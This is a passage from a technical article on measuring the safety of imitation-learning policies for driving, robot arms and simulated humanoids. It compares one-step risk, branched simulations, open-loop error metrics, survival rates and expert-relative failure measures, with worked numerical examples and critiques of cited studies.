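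These are worst cases in systems designed to be hard, so a walking robot or a car may not behave this way. In Foster and colleagues' Walker2D test, which also had continuous actions, the shortfall did not grow with episode length.

The theorem rules out a universal threshold for a safe distance from the expert's action. A discrepancy of 0.01 may be harmless in a system that damps errors but disastrous in one that enlarges them by 5% per step. To calculate a limit on failures from this distance, an evaluator also has to know how much one wrong action raises the chance of failure.

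### The risk of a single action

That rise can serve as the measure itself. The *one-step risk* of a state s is the rise in failure probability if the learner acts once in s and the expert takes over from the next step:

risk(s) = P(failure if the learner acts once, then the expert) − P(failure if the expert acts throughout)

The state includes the time left in the episode. Once a failure event has happened, both probabilities are 1 and the risk is zero.

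Added up over an episode, the one-step risks equal the learner's excess failure probability. To see why, let F(k) be the failure probability when the learner controls the first k steps and the expert controls the rest. F(0) is the expert's failure probability and F(T) is the learner's. Their difference is

F(T) − F(0) = [F(1) − F(0)] + [F(2) − F(1)] + … + [F(T) − F(T−1)]

because every term in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Now take any one bracket, F(k) − F(k−1). Both systems let the learner control the first k − 1 steps, so they arrive at step k with the same distribution of states. The expert controls everything after step k in both. They differ only in who acts at step k, so the bracket equals the average one-step risk in the states that the learner reaches at that step. Adding up the brackets gives

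excess failure probability = T × average one-step risk over the learner's own states

An average risk of 0.00001 over 1,000 steps therefore gives an excess of 0.01, or one percentage point. Ross and colleagues use the same sum to prove their linear bound, but they then replace each bracketed term with the chance of disagreement multiplied by the worst-case damage u, so dangerous and harmless disagreements count the same.

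The drifting car shows how one-step risk differs from discrepancy. Suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds, the car starts 1 metre from the edge, and the expert can turn it back as long as at least 10 centimetres remain. After 22 steps the car has drifted 88 centimetres, and the expert could still save it. The 23rd step takes it to 92 centimetres, after which it will leave the lane whoever is in control. The one-step risk is 0 for the first 22 steps, 1 at the 23rd and 0 afterwards. It adds up to 1 because the learner always fails and the expert never does. The discrepancy is 0.02 radians at every step. For the car that wobbles, the risk is always 0.

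One-step risk is negative when the learner's action is safer than the expert's. Negative values cancel positive ones in the total, so a learner with a total excess of zero may be safer than its expert on bends and more dangerous at junctions. An evaluator should therefore report the sums of the positive and negative values separately.

The formula also applies to a system that switches between the learner and the expert, where the expert's steps have zero risk. Suppose a gate lets the learner act only where the one-step risk is at most 0.00001, and the learner acts in 700 of 1,000 steps. The system's excess failure probability is then at most 0.7 percentage points. A limit on the distance between the learner's and the expert's actions gives no such guarantee unless the designer also knows how quickly danger rises with that distance.

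### Estimating the risk with branched simulations

A simulator that can save and restore its exact state makes it possible to measure one-step risk directly:

1. Run the learner from an ordinary starting position and stop at a randomly chosen step.
2. Copy the simulator's state. Carry out the learner's action in one copy and the expert's in the other.
3. Let the expert finish the episode in both copies.
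4. Score the pair +1 if only the learner's branch contains a failure, −1 if only the expert's branch does, and 0 otherwise.

If the learner's episode ends before the chosen step, the pair scores 0. The average score estimates the average one-step risk, and multiplying it by T gives the excess failure probability. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, collect training data in almost the same way for a method called AggreVaTe, but they run only one branch from each stopping point, with a trial action in place of the learner's.

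Measuring the total by branching takes far more simulation than running the two policies separately. With episodes of 1,000 steps, an average pair takes about 1,500 simulated steps, 500 for the learner and 500 for each of the expert's two branches. If the average risk is 0.00001 and the risk is never negative, the two branches end differently in one pair in 100,000. Estimating an excess of 1 percentage point with a standard error of 0.1 points then takes about 10 million pairs, or 15 billion steps. If the expert fails in 1% of episodes and the learner in 2%, running each policy separately for about 30,000 full episodes gives the same precision in about 60 million steps.

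Even the figure of 10 million pairs holds only if both branches face the same random events, such as gusts of wind and the behaviour of other drivers. If the events are independent and the expert fails in 1% of continuations, the branches end differently by chance in about 2% of pairs, which is 2,000 times the rate of the effect the evaluator wants to detect.

Branching is most useful for finding where the danger comes from. An evaluator can restore one suspicious state and run 1,000 pairs from it, enough to measure a risk of 5 percentage points to within about 0.7. A warning sign that takes little compute, such as a short time to collision, can help choose the states. If 1% of steps account for nearly all the risk, branching only at those steps cuts the 10 million pairs to about 100,000. Some branches still have to start elsewhere, because some dangerous states may not show the warning sign.

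A human expert can't finish thousands of simulated episodes, but the sum can also be computed with the learner finishing them. The evaluator starts from states in the human's recordings, takes the human's recorded action in one branch and the learner's in the other, and lets the learner finish both. The average difference in failure rate between the branches, multiplied by T, again equals the excess failure probability. This requires no further human driving, but the simulator has to reproduce the recorded states accurately.

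### Experts that cannot recover, and experts that always can

The total is correct even for a poor expert, because the derivation does not depend on the expert's skill. The risks of individual states are less reliable. Suppose a simulated cheetah fails if it ends the episode on its back, and the expert has never learned to get up. If the learner tips the cheetah over, all the risk is assigned to that step. Every later action has zero risk, even if the learner passes up several easy chances to get back on its feet, because the expert would fail from there anyway. If a better recovery controller finished the branches, the risks would reflect those missed chances, but the total would then measure the excess over that controller.

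An expert that is much more skilled than the learner causes a different problem. Ross and Bagnell describe a driver who can reach a goal by a short, narrow road between cliffs or by a longer, safe road. Suppose the expert falls in 0.1% of trips on either road, while the learner falls in 30% on the narrow road and 1% on the long one. Turning onto the narrow road has no one-step risk, because the expert is equally safe on both roads, so the danger appears only in the learner's later steering. The one-step risks still add up to the correct total of about 30 percentage points, but they don't show that the easiest remedy is to take the other road.

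An evaluator can find such decisions by letting the learner finish both branches. Ross and Bagnell note that an older method, SEARN, uses the current policy's future cost in this way, but they consider this impractical for imitation learning. The difference between the branches shows how much a single expert correction would help a learner that has to continue alone. This difference no longer adds up to the excess failure probability when averaged over the learner's own states.

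### State-dependent tolerances

A cheaper approach keeps the distance between actions but lets the permitted distance depend on the state. Suppose the expert needs half a second to take control of the drifting car and can then straighten it at once. At speed v, with a distance m to the edge, the largest safe heading error is

tolerance = m / (v × 0.5 s)

| Distance to the edge | Tolerance at 20 m/s | A fixed limit of 0.02 rad is |
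|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.1 rad | Five times too strict |
| 0.2 m | 0.02 rad | Exactly right |
| 0.05 m | 0.005 rad | Four times too loose |

Menda and colleagues make the same argument in their EnsembleDAgger paper, using the example of a robot approaching a wall. They used doubt as a proxy for closeness to failure and reasoned that the permitted distance from the expert's action should shrink as doubt grows. They tried a limit that varied continuously with doubt but settled on two fixed thresholds for their gate, which are easier to interpret.

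The tolerance in state s can be defined as the largest distance from the expert's action within which no action has a one-step risk above a chosen limit r. If risk rises by at most L(s) per unit of distance, a tolerance of r / L(s) is safe. With r = 0.00001, an open road where L is 0.0001 allows a distance of 0.1, while a road beside a barrier where L is 0.01 allows only 0.001. A single threshold for both roads would have to be 0.001, which would trigger calls to the expert on the open road for errors that hardly matter.

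State-dependent tolerances still do not account for the direction of an error. A car near the left edge of the road can safely steer further right than the expert, but a symmetrical tolerance counts that error the same as an equal error to the left. The designer also has to know L(s), which is hard to estimate close to a point of no return because, in a simulator without randomness, the failure probability there can jump from 0 to 1 with an arbitrarily small change in the action.

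### Learning the cost of an action

AggreVaTe uses branched simulations to train the learner to avoid actions with bad consequences. Ross and Bagnell motivate it with the example of a car near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A method that rewards only agreement with the expert could therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

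Like DAgger, the method works in rounds. Each training example consists of the state, the time, the trial action and the total cost that followed, called the *cost-to-go*. One version fits a network that predicts this cost for every action, and the learner chooses the action with the lowest prediction. If failure is the only cost, subtracting the predicted cost of the expert's action from that of the learner's gives an estimate of one-step risk. The network can produce this estimate in any state without further simulation.

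The method's guarantee is also linear in T, but without the separate factor u. Its error term is the average extra cost-to-go of the learner's actions compared with the best available ones, so a mistake beside the cliff adds more to this term than one on an open road.

However, each AggreVaTe episode gives only one training example, while a DAgger episode of 1,000 steps gives 1,000. If the trial actions are random, part of Ross and Bagnell's bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible actions. Dividing each of the cheetah's six torques into five levels gives 15,625 combinations, with a square root of 125. Trying random actions beside a cliff is also acceptable only in simulation. Ross and Bagnell's case for AggreVaTe rests on proofs, which don't show how accurately a network would predict rare failures.

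### Learned safety scores

Two studies from one group test learned scores on robot arms rather than in locomotion or driving. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) starts with three quantities: whether the camera can see the target object, whether the view resembles the training data, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. A small network weights them according to the stage of the task and combines them into a score h, which is negative when the task seems likely to fail. A second network, Q, predicts the lowest discounted value of h over the rest of the episode if the learner takes a given action and then carries on.

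To train Q, Ahmed and Begum ran the learner about 500 times per task in a visual reconstruction of the workspace, with displaced objects and added noise. About 40% of the runs failed. After training, the robot carries out the learner's action if Q is at least zero. Otherwise, a recovery procedure adjusts the action in small steps toward higher Q.

*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026), the group's companion paper, builds a set of safe robot positions. In these positions, the camera can see the target object, the view is familiar, and the gripper is within a certain range of the object, clear of the table and pointing roughly downwards. The paper's *execution guarantee* means that the learner achieves its own maximum success rate whenever it stays inside this set. A recovery controller makes the smallest change to the learner's action that should keep the robot inside.

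| Test | Success, learner alone | Success with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TAIL-Safe, two tasks in simulation | 20.0% and 23.3% | 100% on both |
| TAIL-Safe, the same two tasks on a real robot | 25.0% and 20.0% | 100% on both |
| Companion paper, simulation, no clutter, stronger learner | 91–93% | 100% |
| Companion paper, simulation, clutter, same learner | 48–52% | 78–80% |
| Companion paper, real robot, no clutter, same learner | 55–62% | 85–87% |

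The improvements are large, but the right-hand column describes combined systems. TAIL-Safe's perfect scores come from 200 runs per task in simulation and 50 on the real robot, and 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. Some of the lower rates also don't fit the stated number of runs, since 25.0% of 50 would be 12.5 successes. In the companion paper, the robot still failed about one time in seven with recovery. An execution guarantee allows this because the learner is measured only against its own best performance, so a learner that never exceeds 60% could satisfy the guarantee at 60%.

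Ahmed and Begum compared TAIL-Safe with a method that uses doubt to flag unsafe steps. They measured doubt as the variance in the actions of five trained copies of the learner. It ranked an unsafe step above a safe one only 52.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the learner was about to fail in familiar surroundings, the copies tended to produce the same wrong action. Doubt had worked much better in Menda and colleagues' pendulum test and Kelly and colleagues' driving test, so its value seems to depend heavily on the task.

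Looking ahead also helped, since Q separated safe from unsafe about three times as well as h in states where h was positive but the episode later failed. The weighting network's 99.3% accuracy on 270 runs is weaker evidence. Its training set had the same number of runs, with the same split between safe and unsafe, so the figure probably measures how well the network fits its own training data. Ahmed and Begum also judged the competing recovery methods by their own Q, which favours the method trained to raise it.

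Neither score measures one-step risk. Q assumes that the learner keeps acting after the current action, which suits a robot without an expert on call, and it predicts a minimum of chosen scores instead of a probability of failure. Training also lowers Q as an action moves away from one in a successful run, so Q still depends partly on distance. The companion paper's score has no look-ahead. Its printed formula for the camera view multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1 and requires the product to be at least zero. Every state meets that condition, so the experiments must have used a different cut-off.

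Branched simulations could independently test scores like these. An evaluator would measure the one-step risk in a few hundred saved states, some near failures and some ordinary, and check whether the score ranks the states in the same order as the measured risk. For a score like Q, the learner would have to stay in control until each branch ends, because Q is defined on the assumption that no expert takes over.

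## Scoring driving and humanoid motion against recorded trajectories

Branched simulations need a simulator that can restore an exact state, but a recording of human driving contains only what the cameras saw and what the driver did next. An open-loop test only compares the learner's actions with the driver's on those images, so it can give a safe learner and a dangerous one the same score.

### One red light, scored both ways

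Suppose a human drives towards a red light at 10 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared over the last 25 metres and stops at the line. The recording has 10 frames per second and lasts 20 seconds, with 10 seconds of approach, 5 of braking and 5 at rest. Two learners each have to choose the car's speed for the next frame:

- Learner A always keeps the current speed.
- Learner B keeps the current speed until stopping at the line would take a deceleration of 3.33 metres per second squared, and then brakes that hard.

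The open-loop test runs both learners on the 200 recorded frames. The human always brakes early enough that a deceleration of 2 would stop the car at the line, so B never reaches its trigger and its output matches A's in every frame. Both are wrong by 0.2 metres per second in the 50 braking frames and correct in the other 150, so they appear accurate, with an average error of 0.05 metres per second.

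In the closed-loop test, neither learner slows down 25 metres from the line. B starts braking at 15 metres and stops at the line three seconds later, while A drives through the red light at full speed. Scoring against the recording didn't reveal A's failure to brake because every frame started from the human's speed, which already reflected the human's braking.

A stricter open-loop test asks for a planned path over several seconds and measures the *average displacement error*:

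ADE = average over t of ‖planned position at t − recorded position at t‖

Suppose the plan starts when the human begins to brake. After 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds, A's planned position is 1, 4, 9 and 16 metres ahead of the human's, so its ADE is 7.5 metres. B's is about 1.7 metres. Scoring the longer plan distinguishes the two learners, but ADE doesn't depend on the direction of the error. A plan that matches the human's speed exactly but runs 1.7 metres to the right gets the same score as B, and it could take the car into a row of parked cars.

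### How well recorded error predicted driving in CARLA

Codevilla and colleagues measured how closely the two kinds of test agree. They trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA from a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection". The networks differed in depth, loss function, regularisation, the balance of steering angles in training, and the type and amount of training data, with the amount ranging from 0.2 to 80 hours. They ran both tests on each network at 11 points during training.

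A closed-loop test consisted of 25 trips through traffic to a goal. The network only steered, while the privileged expert controlled the throttle and brake, so the results provide little evidence about whether a network would brake in time.

Codevilla and colleagues used three measures of driving: the share of trips completed, the average share of the distance to the goal covered, and the kilometres driven between infractions such as collisions or driving on the pavement. They compared the share of trips completed with six offline metrics. In the table, a is the expert's steering angle, â is the network's, v is the car's speed and "abs" means absolute value. Each metric is an average over all recorded frames.

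| Offline metric | Value for one frame | Correlation with trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (a − â)² | 0.39 |
| Absolute error | abs(a − â) | 0.61 |
| Speed-weighted error | v × abs(a − â) | No improvement |
| Accumulated error | abs(sum of v × (a − â) from this frame to T frames later) | No improvement |
| Classification error | 1 if a and â differ on left, straight or right; otherwise 0 | 0.65 |
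| Thresholded relative error | 1 if abs(a − â) is at least α × abs(a); otherwise 0 | 0.64 |

The correlations are given as absolute values, but more error generally meant fewer completed trips. They come from a town and weather absent from training, with recordings from a single forward-facing camera. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in completed trips that a straight-line fit explains, which was about 15% for squared error, the usual training loss, and about 42% for the best of the six metrics.

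These six correlations are imprecise. For each metric, Codevilla and colleagues dropped the half of the results that scored worst on it, so the correlations describe partly different sets of networks. Removing the worst results also tends to lower a correlation, as does noise in the driving test, where a network that completes half its trips has a standard error of 10 percentage points over 25 trips. The gap between 0.39 and 0.61 is probably real, but 0.61, 0.64 and 0.65 are too close to rank.

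### Side cameras and accumulated error

Changing the recordings raised the correlation more than changing the error formula did. When Codevilla and colleagues kept squared error but used recordings in which the expert had to recover from injected steering noise, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.54. Adding two cameras, facing 30 degrees left and right, raised it to 0.77.

A side camera sees roughly what the front camera would see if the car had turned off course. Testing the network on these images shows how it responds to positions that the expert avoids but the network may get into. This makes an open-loop test, in which the network never controls the car, more representative of closed-loop driving.

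Accumulated error didn't improve the correlation, which surprised Codevilla and colleagues. It had looked promising because, unlike squared error, it separates a steady drift from a harmless wobble. One likely reason is that a recording puts the car back on the expert's path at every frame. The metric therefore adds up the errors the network would make if someone kept correcting its position, and doesn't measure how the network steers after it has drifted.

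Weighting by speed may also have failed because the expert slowed down for turns, which made errors there count for less. When one badly driving network crashed, it was usually in a turn.

That network was one of two with similar prediction errors that Codevilla and colleagues examined in detail. The first trained on squared error with only the front camera, and the second on absolute error with three cameras. Their predictions looked similar over time, and both often differed from the expert's steering. The first made one large, brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average error. When the networks drove, the first crashed on every trip and the second completed most of its trips.

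### Choosing a network by its score

Developers use offline error to choose between versions of a network. Codevilla and colleagues simulated this by varying six training choices one at a time and testing the resulting networks in two towns, for a total of 12 selections. The network with the lowest squared error was also the best driver in 6 of them. Picking at random would have found the best driver about 5 times, allowing for ties. Choosing by thresholded relative error, with α set to 0.1, found it 10 times.

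Ten out of 12 is encouraging, but some of the winners completed only one more trip than the runner-up. The metric also gives no threshold for safety. One network's steering angle differed from the expert's by at least 10% in 89% of frames, yet it completed 24 of 25 trips in the familiar town. The expert's angle is close to zero on a straight road, so even a tiny error there counts toward the 89%.

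Completed trips are an imperfect measure of safety too. They correlated at 0.77 with the distance between infractions and at 0.80 with the share of the route covered, but those two measures correlated at only 0.44 with each other. Some networks evidently got far towards the goal while breaking rules or hitting things. An offline score that predicts completed trips may predict crashes less well.

Codevilla and colleagues also scored three existing networks on 1,816 real dashboard-camera videos. The networks had to classify the driver's action as accelerating, braking, turning left or turning right. The worst was correct in 78.0% of cases and the best in 83.3%, but these overall scores obscure a weakness in turns, where the figures dropped to 32.4% and 50.7%. The networks never drove, so the results can't show whether the better classifier is also the safer driver.

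Some researchers responded by abandoning offline error. Wadekar, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Towards End-to-End Deep Learning for Autonomous Racing*, cite the weak correlation and require five consecutive laps without a collision. They also record lap time and whether the car crosses the edge of the track. The edge check is useful because one network finished all five laps at 50 miles per hour but crossed the edge line.

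Five laps is a short test, and a network that crashes on 30% of laps would pass it about one time in six. Wadekar and colleagues also corrected the data, retrained and tested again until a network passed, which gives an unreliable network several chances to pass by luck. They tested on the same track they had used for training, so a pass doesn't show how the network would drive on other roads.

### The recorded human as target, ceiling or excuse

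Average displacement error (ADE) penalizes any departure from the human's path, so it is a poor way to score B, which stops safely at the red light but later than the human did.

An evaluator can instead score what would happen if the car followed the plan. A cheap version starts from a recorded scene, simulates the planned path for a few seconds and moves the other cars exactly as they moved in the recording. One possible score is

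score = (1 if no collision, else 0) × (1 if no road rule broken, else 0) × (share of the achievable progress)

Learner A scores 0 for running the light, and Learner B scores close to 1 despite braking late. The human driver's score on the same scale serves as an informal *ceiling*. If careful humans average 0.95, much of the missing 0.05 probably reflects faults in the scoring, and a learner at 0.94 has little left to gain. A learner can still exceed the ceiling, either by driving better than the human or by exploiting something the formula leaves out.

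This kind of simulation, which falls between the two tests, detects a plan that leads to a collision within a few seconds but misses a slow drift that takes longer to become dangerous. The other cars also cannot react to the learner. Suppose the human stopped at the line and the car behind stopped 3 metres back. If a cautious learner stops 10 metres short of the line, the recorded car drives into it, and the evaluator counts a collision that an attentive driver would have avoided.

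Under the Waymo ratings described earlier, a learner can get full credit for a sensible path that the recorded driver didn't take. The driver's own score again serves as a ceiling. However, the ratings apply only to plans, so the learner's earlier steering never affects the situations it faces later.

In the third role the human is an *excuse*. A benchmark that forgives violations the human also committed uses a filter of this form:

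counted violation = (learner's violation) × (1 − human's violation)

where each violation is 1 if it occurred and 0 if not. The filter makes sense when a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way past is over a solid line. Without it, a learner that sensibly goes round the van scores worse than one that waits behind it forever.

The filter can also remove violations that should count. In the van scene, the human may have waited for a gap before crossing the line, while the learner crosses it into oncoming traffic. Because both committed the same violation, the filter removes the learner's. An evaluator can avoid this by applying the filter only to traffic rules and counting every collision, regardless of what the human did.

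A filtered rate also differs from an excess failure probability. Suppose the human commits a violation in 40 of 1,000 scenes, the learner in 60, and both in 30. The learner then commits a violation in 30 scenes where the human does not, but its total is only 20 scenes higher than the human's.

| Way of counting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's own violation rate | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |
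| Excess over the human | 60 − 40 = 20 of 1,000 | 2 percentage points |
| Rate after the filter | 60 − 30 = 30 of 1,000 | 3% |

The filtered rate is higher than the excess because it does not subtract the 10 scenes in which only the human broke a rule. If the learner had broken rules in exactly the same 40 scenes as the human, its filtered rate would be zero, although it would have broken a rule in 4% of scenes. A report that uses the filter should therefore also give the unfiltered rate.

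### Tracking recorded human motion

Researchers who train simulated humanoids to copy recorded people must also choose what to score. The recording gives the person's joint angles over time but not the commands that would produce them in a simulated body, so evaluators measure how far the humanoid's body positions are from the person's instead of comparing actions. The humanoid learns through reinforcement learning, with a reward for staying close to the recorded motion.

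An evaluator can define success as staying within a set distance of the reference. Jammot and Özdil (2026), in *ImpedanceMimic*, give the rule for PHC, an earlier humanoid controller from 2023. A motion counts as a success if the body's average position error never exceeds half a metre:

success if, at every time t, the average of ‖pⱼ(t) − pⱼ\*(t)‖ over all body parts j is at most 0.5 m

where pⱼ is the simulated position of a body part and pⱼ\* is its position in the recording. By this rule PHC succeeded on 96.4% of 140 test motions. Jammot and Özdil's reimplementation, which trained on about a third as many recordings, succeeded on 92.2%.

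For their own controllers, they measure *survival*, the share of a recording that the figure completes before its pelvis drops below 0.4 metres or the simulation breaks down numerically. Survival doesn't depend on how closely the figure follows the recording.

Two invented motions show how both rules can go wrong. In the first, a figure walking at 1.2 metres per second stumbles, takes an extra step to catch itself and carries on half a second behind the recording, which leaves it 0.6 metres from where it should be. In the second, the recorded person stands still while the figure topples forward without bending, and the recording ends when the figure is leaning at 30 degrees. If the average height of its body parts is 0.8 metres when upright, their average position error is about 0.41 metres. A pelvis that started at 0.9 metres is still 0.78 metres above the ground.

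| Motion | Largest average position error | Half-metre rule | Pelvis rule | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers from a stumble and walks on late | 0.60 m | Failure | Survives | Yes |
| Is toppling when the recording ends | 0.41 m | Success | Survives | No |

The half-metre rule misclassifies both motions. The pelvis rule classifies the stumble correctly but misses the topple, because the check ends before the topple becomes a fall. Evaluators could catch such cases by running the simulation for another two or three seconds with the last recorded pose as the target, although a learner that has never trained to hold that pose might fall for that reason alone.

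Survival also differs from the share of recordings completed without a fall, because it counts the time before a fall. A figure that always fell nine seconds into a ten-second recording would have 90% survival but a 100% failure probability. A fall can remove at most the whole recording, so the share of recordings that end early is at least 100% minus the average survival. In jumping, the best controller that Jammot and Özdil tested averaged 83.8% survival, so at least 16% of its jumping recordings ended early, and the true share is probably higher.

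### Closeness, survival and the simulator

Jammot and Özdil compared ways of driving the joints, using recordings of 129 people walking, running, standing, moving sideways, bending and jumping. In two of the four main versions, a feedback rule turns a target angle into a torque:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) + damping × (target speed − actual speed)

One version keeps stiffness and damping fixed, while ImpedanceMimic sets new values for every joint every 10 milliseconds. A third version outputs torques directly, and a fourth controls simulated muscles. Each number below averages five training runs and weights the six activities equally. The last two columns show results for the same trained policies after a change to the simulator.

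| Version | Joint-angle error | Survival | Survival with observations 20 ms late | Survival with doubled contact spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImpedanceMimic | 2.28° | 96.9% | 93.5% | 71.5% |
| Fixed stiffness and damping | 2.91° | 93.0% | 65.6% | 56.2% |
| Direct torque | 4.48° | 95.4% | 3.3% | 75.3% |
| Muscles | 7.18° | 84.8% | 35.9% | 40.9% |

How closely the direct-torque and fixed versions followed the recordings did not reliably indicate which would stay upright. Before any change, the direct-torque version followed the recordings less closely but survived longer. In bending, its joint-angle error was 4.62 degrees against the fixed version's 2.76, but its survival was 96.8% against 91.3%. On people absent from training, the fixed version survived longer, at 91.5% against 79.2%.

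A 20-millisecond delay moved direct torque from second place to last because all its corrections go through the policy, which was now reacting to old information. ImpedanceMimic lost only 3.4 points because its feedback rule still used the current joint angles at every 2-millisecond simulation step.

The contact spheres represent the soles of the feet. A larger sphere moves the point of contact further when the foot tilts, which changes how the foot rolls from heel to toe. Every version lost at least 20 points when the radius doubled, and direct torque became the version with the best survival. No version lost more than 1.2 points when friction fell by 40%. Random pushes of up to a fifth of body weight caused a loss of 5.7 points with muscles and less than 1 point otherwise.

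The method of numerical integration matters too. When the simulator calculates the feedback torque from the current state and holds it for a whole time step, damping makes a joint unstable above

2 × inertia / length of the time step

A swinging foot has little inertia, so its damping limit is low. Jammot and Özdil therefore capped the fixed version's damping under this scheme, and retrained it without the cap under two schemes that remove the limit. Its survival rose from 93.0% to 93.5% under one and 95.7% under the other. On activities left out of training, it rose from 69.8% to 78.9% and 80.8%. The body, recordings and reward were unchanged, so this increase of 9 to 11 points came from how the simulator computes forces.

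A simulator can even hold the figure up with an outside force. SimPoE, another controller that Jammot and Özdil rebuilt for comparison, is allowed to apply one directly to the pelvis. With that force, its survival rate was 96.4% on people it had trained on, nearly as high as ImpedanceMimic's. Without it, the rate fell to 85%. On activities left out of training, removing the force cut survival from 93% to 56%. A real robot has no such force, so only the results without it are relevant to the robot's balance.

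The recordings are also an imperfect standard for the simulated figures. The figures have no arms, which people use to recover balance, and Jammot and Özdil suggest this is one reason every version did worse in jumping, bending and sideways movement. Matching the person's pose also does not guarantee matching the forces under the feet. When Jammot and Özdil removed the reward for reproducing measured ground forces, every version followed the joint angles more closely but reproduced the vertical force less accurately, so a score based on pose alone would have improved.

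## Comparing the learner's failures with the expert's

Unlike a recorded driver, a simulated expert can face the same test conditions as the learner, so an evaluator can count how often each one fails. Suppose the expert fails in 10 of 1,000 episodes and the learner in 20. The learner's excess failure probability is 1 percentage point. Its *risk ratio*, the learner's failure probability divided by the expert's, is 2. Ranking learners by excess failure probability can give the opposite order from ranking them by risk ratio.

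### Differences and ratios

| Task | Expert fails | Learner fails | Excess failure probability | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| B | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 |
| C | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.099 points | 100 |
| D | Never | 0.1% | 0.1 points | Undefined |

Over 100,000 episodes, the learner in task A causes 10,000 more failures than its expert, and the learner in task C causes 99 more. The ratio of learner failures to expert failures still makes C look far worse, because it grows very large when the expert almost never fails. The excess can instead make a serious risk look negligible. At C's excess of 0.099 percentage points, a fleet that makes a million trips a day would have 990 extra crashes daily.

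Ratios are also unstable when the expert rarely fails. If the expert fails once in 1,000 episodes and the learner five times, the ratio is 5. If the expert failed twice, the ratio would be 2.5, and if it never failed, the ratio would be undefined. The excess failure rate would only change from 0.4 percentage points to 0.3 or 0.5.

If the expert never fails, adding a small constant to avoid dividing by zero makes the ratio depend heavily on the constant chosen. A learner that fails in 0.5% of episodes would get a ratio of 6 if 0.001 were added to both failure rates, and 51 if 0.0001 were added. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds such a constant when dividing a policy's cost by a cost limit, but this is harmless there because the limits are 10 or more.

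A ratio between two learners also doesn't show how often either one fails. *SafeMIL* (2025) describes a method that learns partly from examples of what to avoid. Its best competitor's constraint cost was 5.54 times as high in a Walker2D speed task and 29.88 times as high in an Ant speed task. A ratio of 30 could mean 30 speeding steps against 1, or 900 against 30.

The excess also appears in learning theory. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can query a mentor, and define its regret as

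regret = P(mentor avoids catastrophe) − P(agent avoids catastrophe)

The aim is for total regret to approach zero as the run gets longer. It would not be enough for average regret per step to approach zero, since a long run could still end in a catastrophe. The regret formula scores the mentor on the situations that the agent met, so it gives the mentor no credit for avoiding difficult situations. Measuring the agent's excess failures over the mentor's in separate runs does give that credit.

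A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), also considers a version that adds up the differences in risk at each step. When risks are small, this sum is close to the difference in overall failure probability. If the agent's risk is 0.00002 per step and the mentor's is 0.00001, the difference over 1,000 steps is 0.985 percentage points and the sum is 1 point. With risks 100 times as high, the difference is 23 points and the sum is 100, so the sum no longer measures a difference in failure probability.

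### Expert-normalised return

Many imitation studies report return on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert scores 100%:

normalised return = 100% × (J(learner) − J(random)) / (J(expert) − J(random))

A learner can score 100% while failing twice as often as its expert. Here is an invented example for the hopper, with a random policy that earns 20:

| | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
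| Return without a fall | 3,000 | 3,111 |
| Return with a fall | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with a fall | 5% | 10% |
| Average return | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Normalised return | 100% | 100% |

The learner makes up for its extra falls by hopping about 11 centimetres per second faster in the other episodes. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in an obstacle task, where the method with the highest reward violated the constraints more than the methods designed for safety.

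The meaning of 100% also varies. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows a benchmark that sets 0% at the worst episode in the training data and 100% at the best. If those episodes come from an expert whose rewards range from 1,000 to 3,200 and average 2,900, the expert scores 86% on that scale.

### Relative cost error

When the expert is an optimiser, an evaluator can compare the learner's cost with the lowest cost the optimiser found for the same task. Goikoetxea and Palacián (2026), in *GCIMOPT*, trained small networks to imitate such an optimiser and measured

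relative cost error = 100% × (J − J\*) / J\*

where J is the learner's cost, a weighted mix of time and control effort, and J\* is the optimiser's. They used 2,000 test cases per task, each with an optimal trajectory to the goal. The expert therefore never fails in these tests, and a network's failure rate is also its excess. Failure here means not reaching the goal within the time limit, which need not involve a crash.

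| Task and units per layer | Failed to reach the goal | Relative cost error |
|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole, 32 | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Cart balancing a pole, 64 | 5.2% | 27.3% |
| Cart balancing a pole, 128 | 5.7% | 29.9% |
| Three-dimensional drone, 32 | 72.0% | 207.4% |
| Three-dimensional drone, 64 | 30.2% | 121.5% |
| Three-dimensional drone, 128 | 2.2% | 60.1% |
| Robot arm, 32 | 5.2% | 19.7% |
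| Robot arm, 64 | 1.5% | −0.3% |
| Robot arm, 128 | 1.3% | −0.2% |

On the cart, the smallest network failed about twice as often as the others but had the lowest cost error. This may be partly because Goikoetxea and Palacián define the error only for runs that reach the goal. Suppose one network reaches the goal only from the easy half of the starting positions, with an error of 10%, and another reaches it from all of them, with errors of 10% on the easy half and 50% on the hard half. The first averages 10% and the second 30%, although the second is better. The five training runs varied too much to settle the ranking on the cart, but this measure can produce such a reversal in any task. Comparing costs only on the cases that both networks complete would prevent it.

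The robot arm's errors can be negative because a network's run ends when the arm comes within 2 centimetres of the goal, while the optimiser has to reach the exact point. The network therefore stops slightly sooner, which doesn't mean that it beats the optimum.

The drone experiment is another example of low imitation error without good control. As the error fell during training, the success rate first rose and then dropped sharply. Goikoetxea and Palacián suspect that closer imitation led to aggressive manoeuvres that destabilised the drone.

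### A margin fixed in advance

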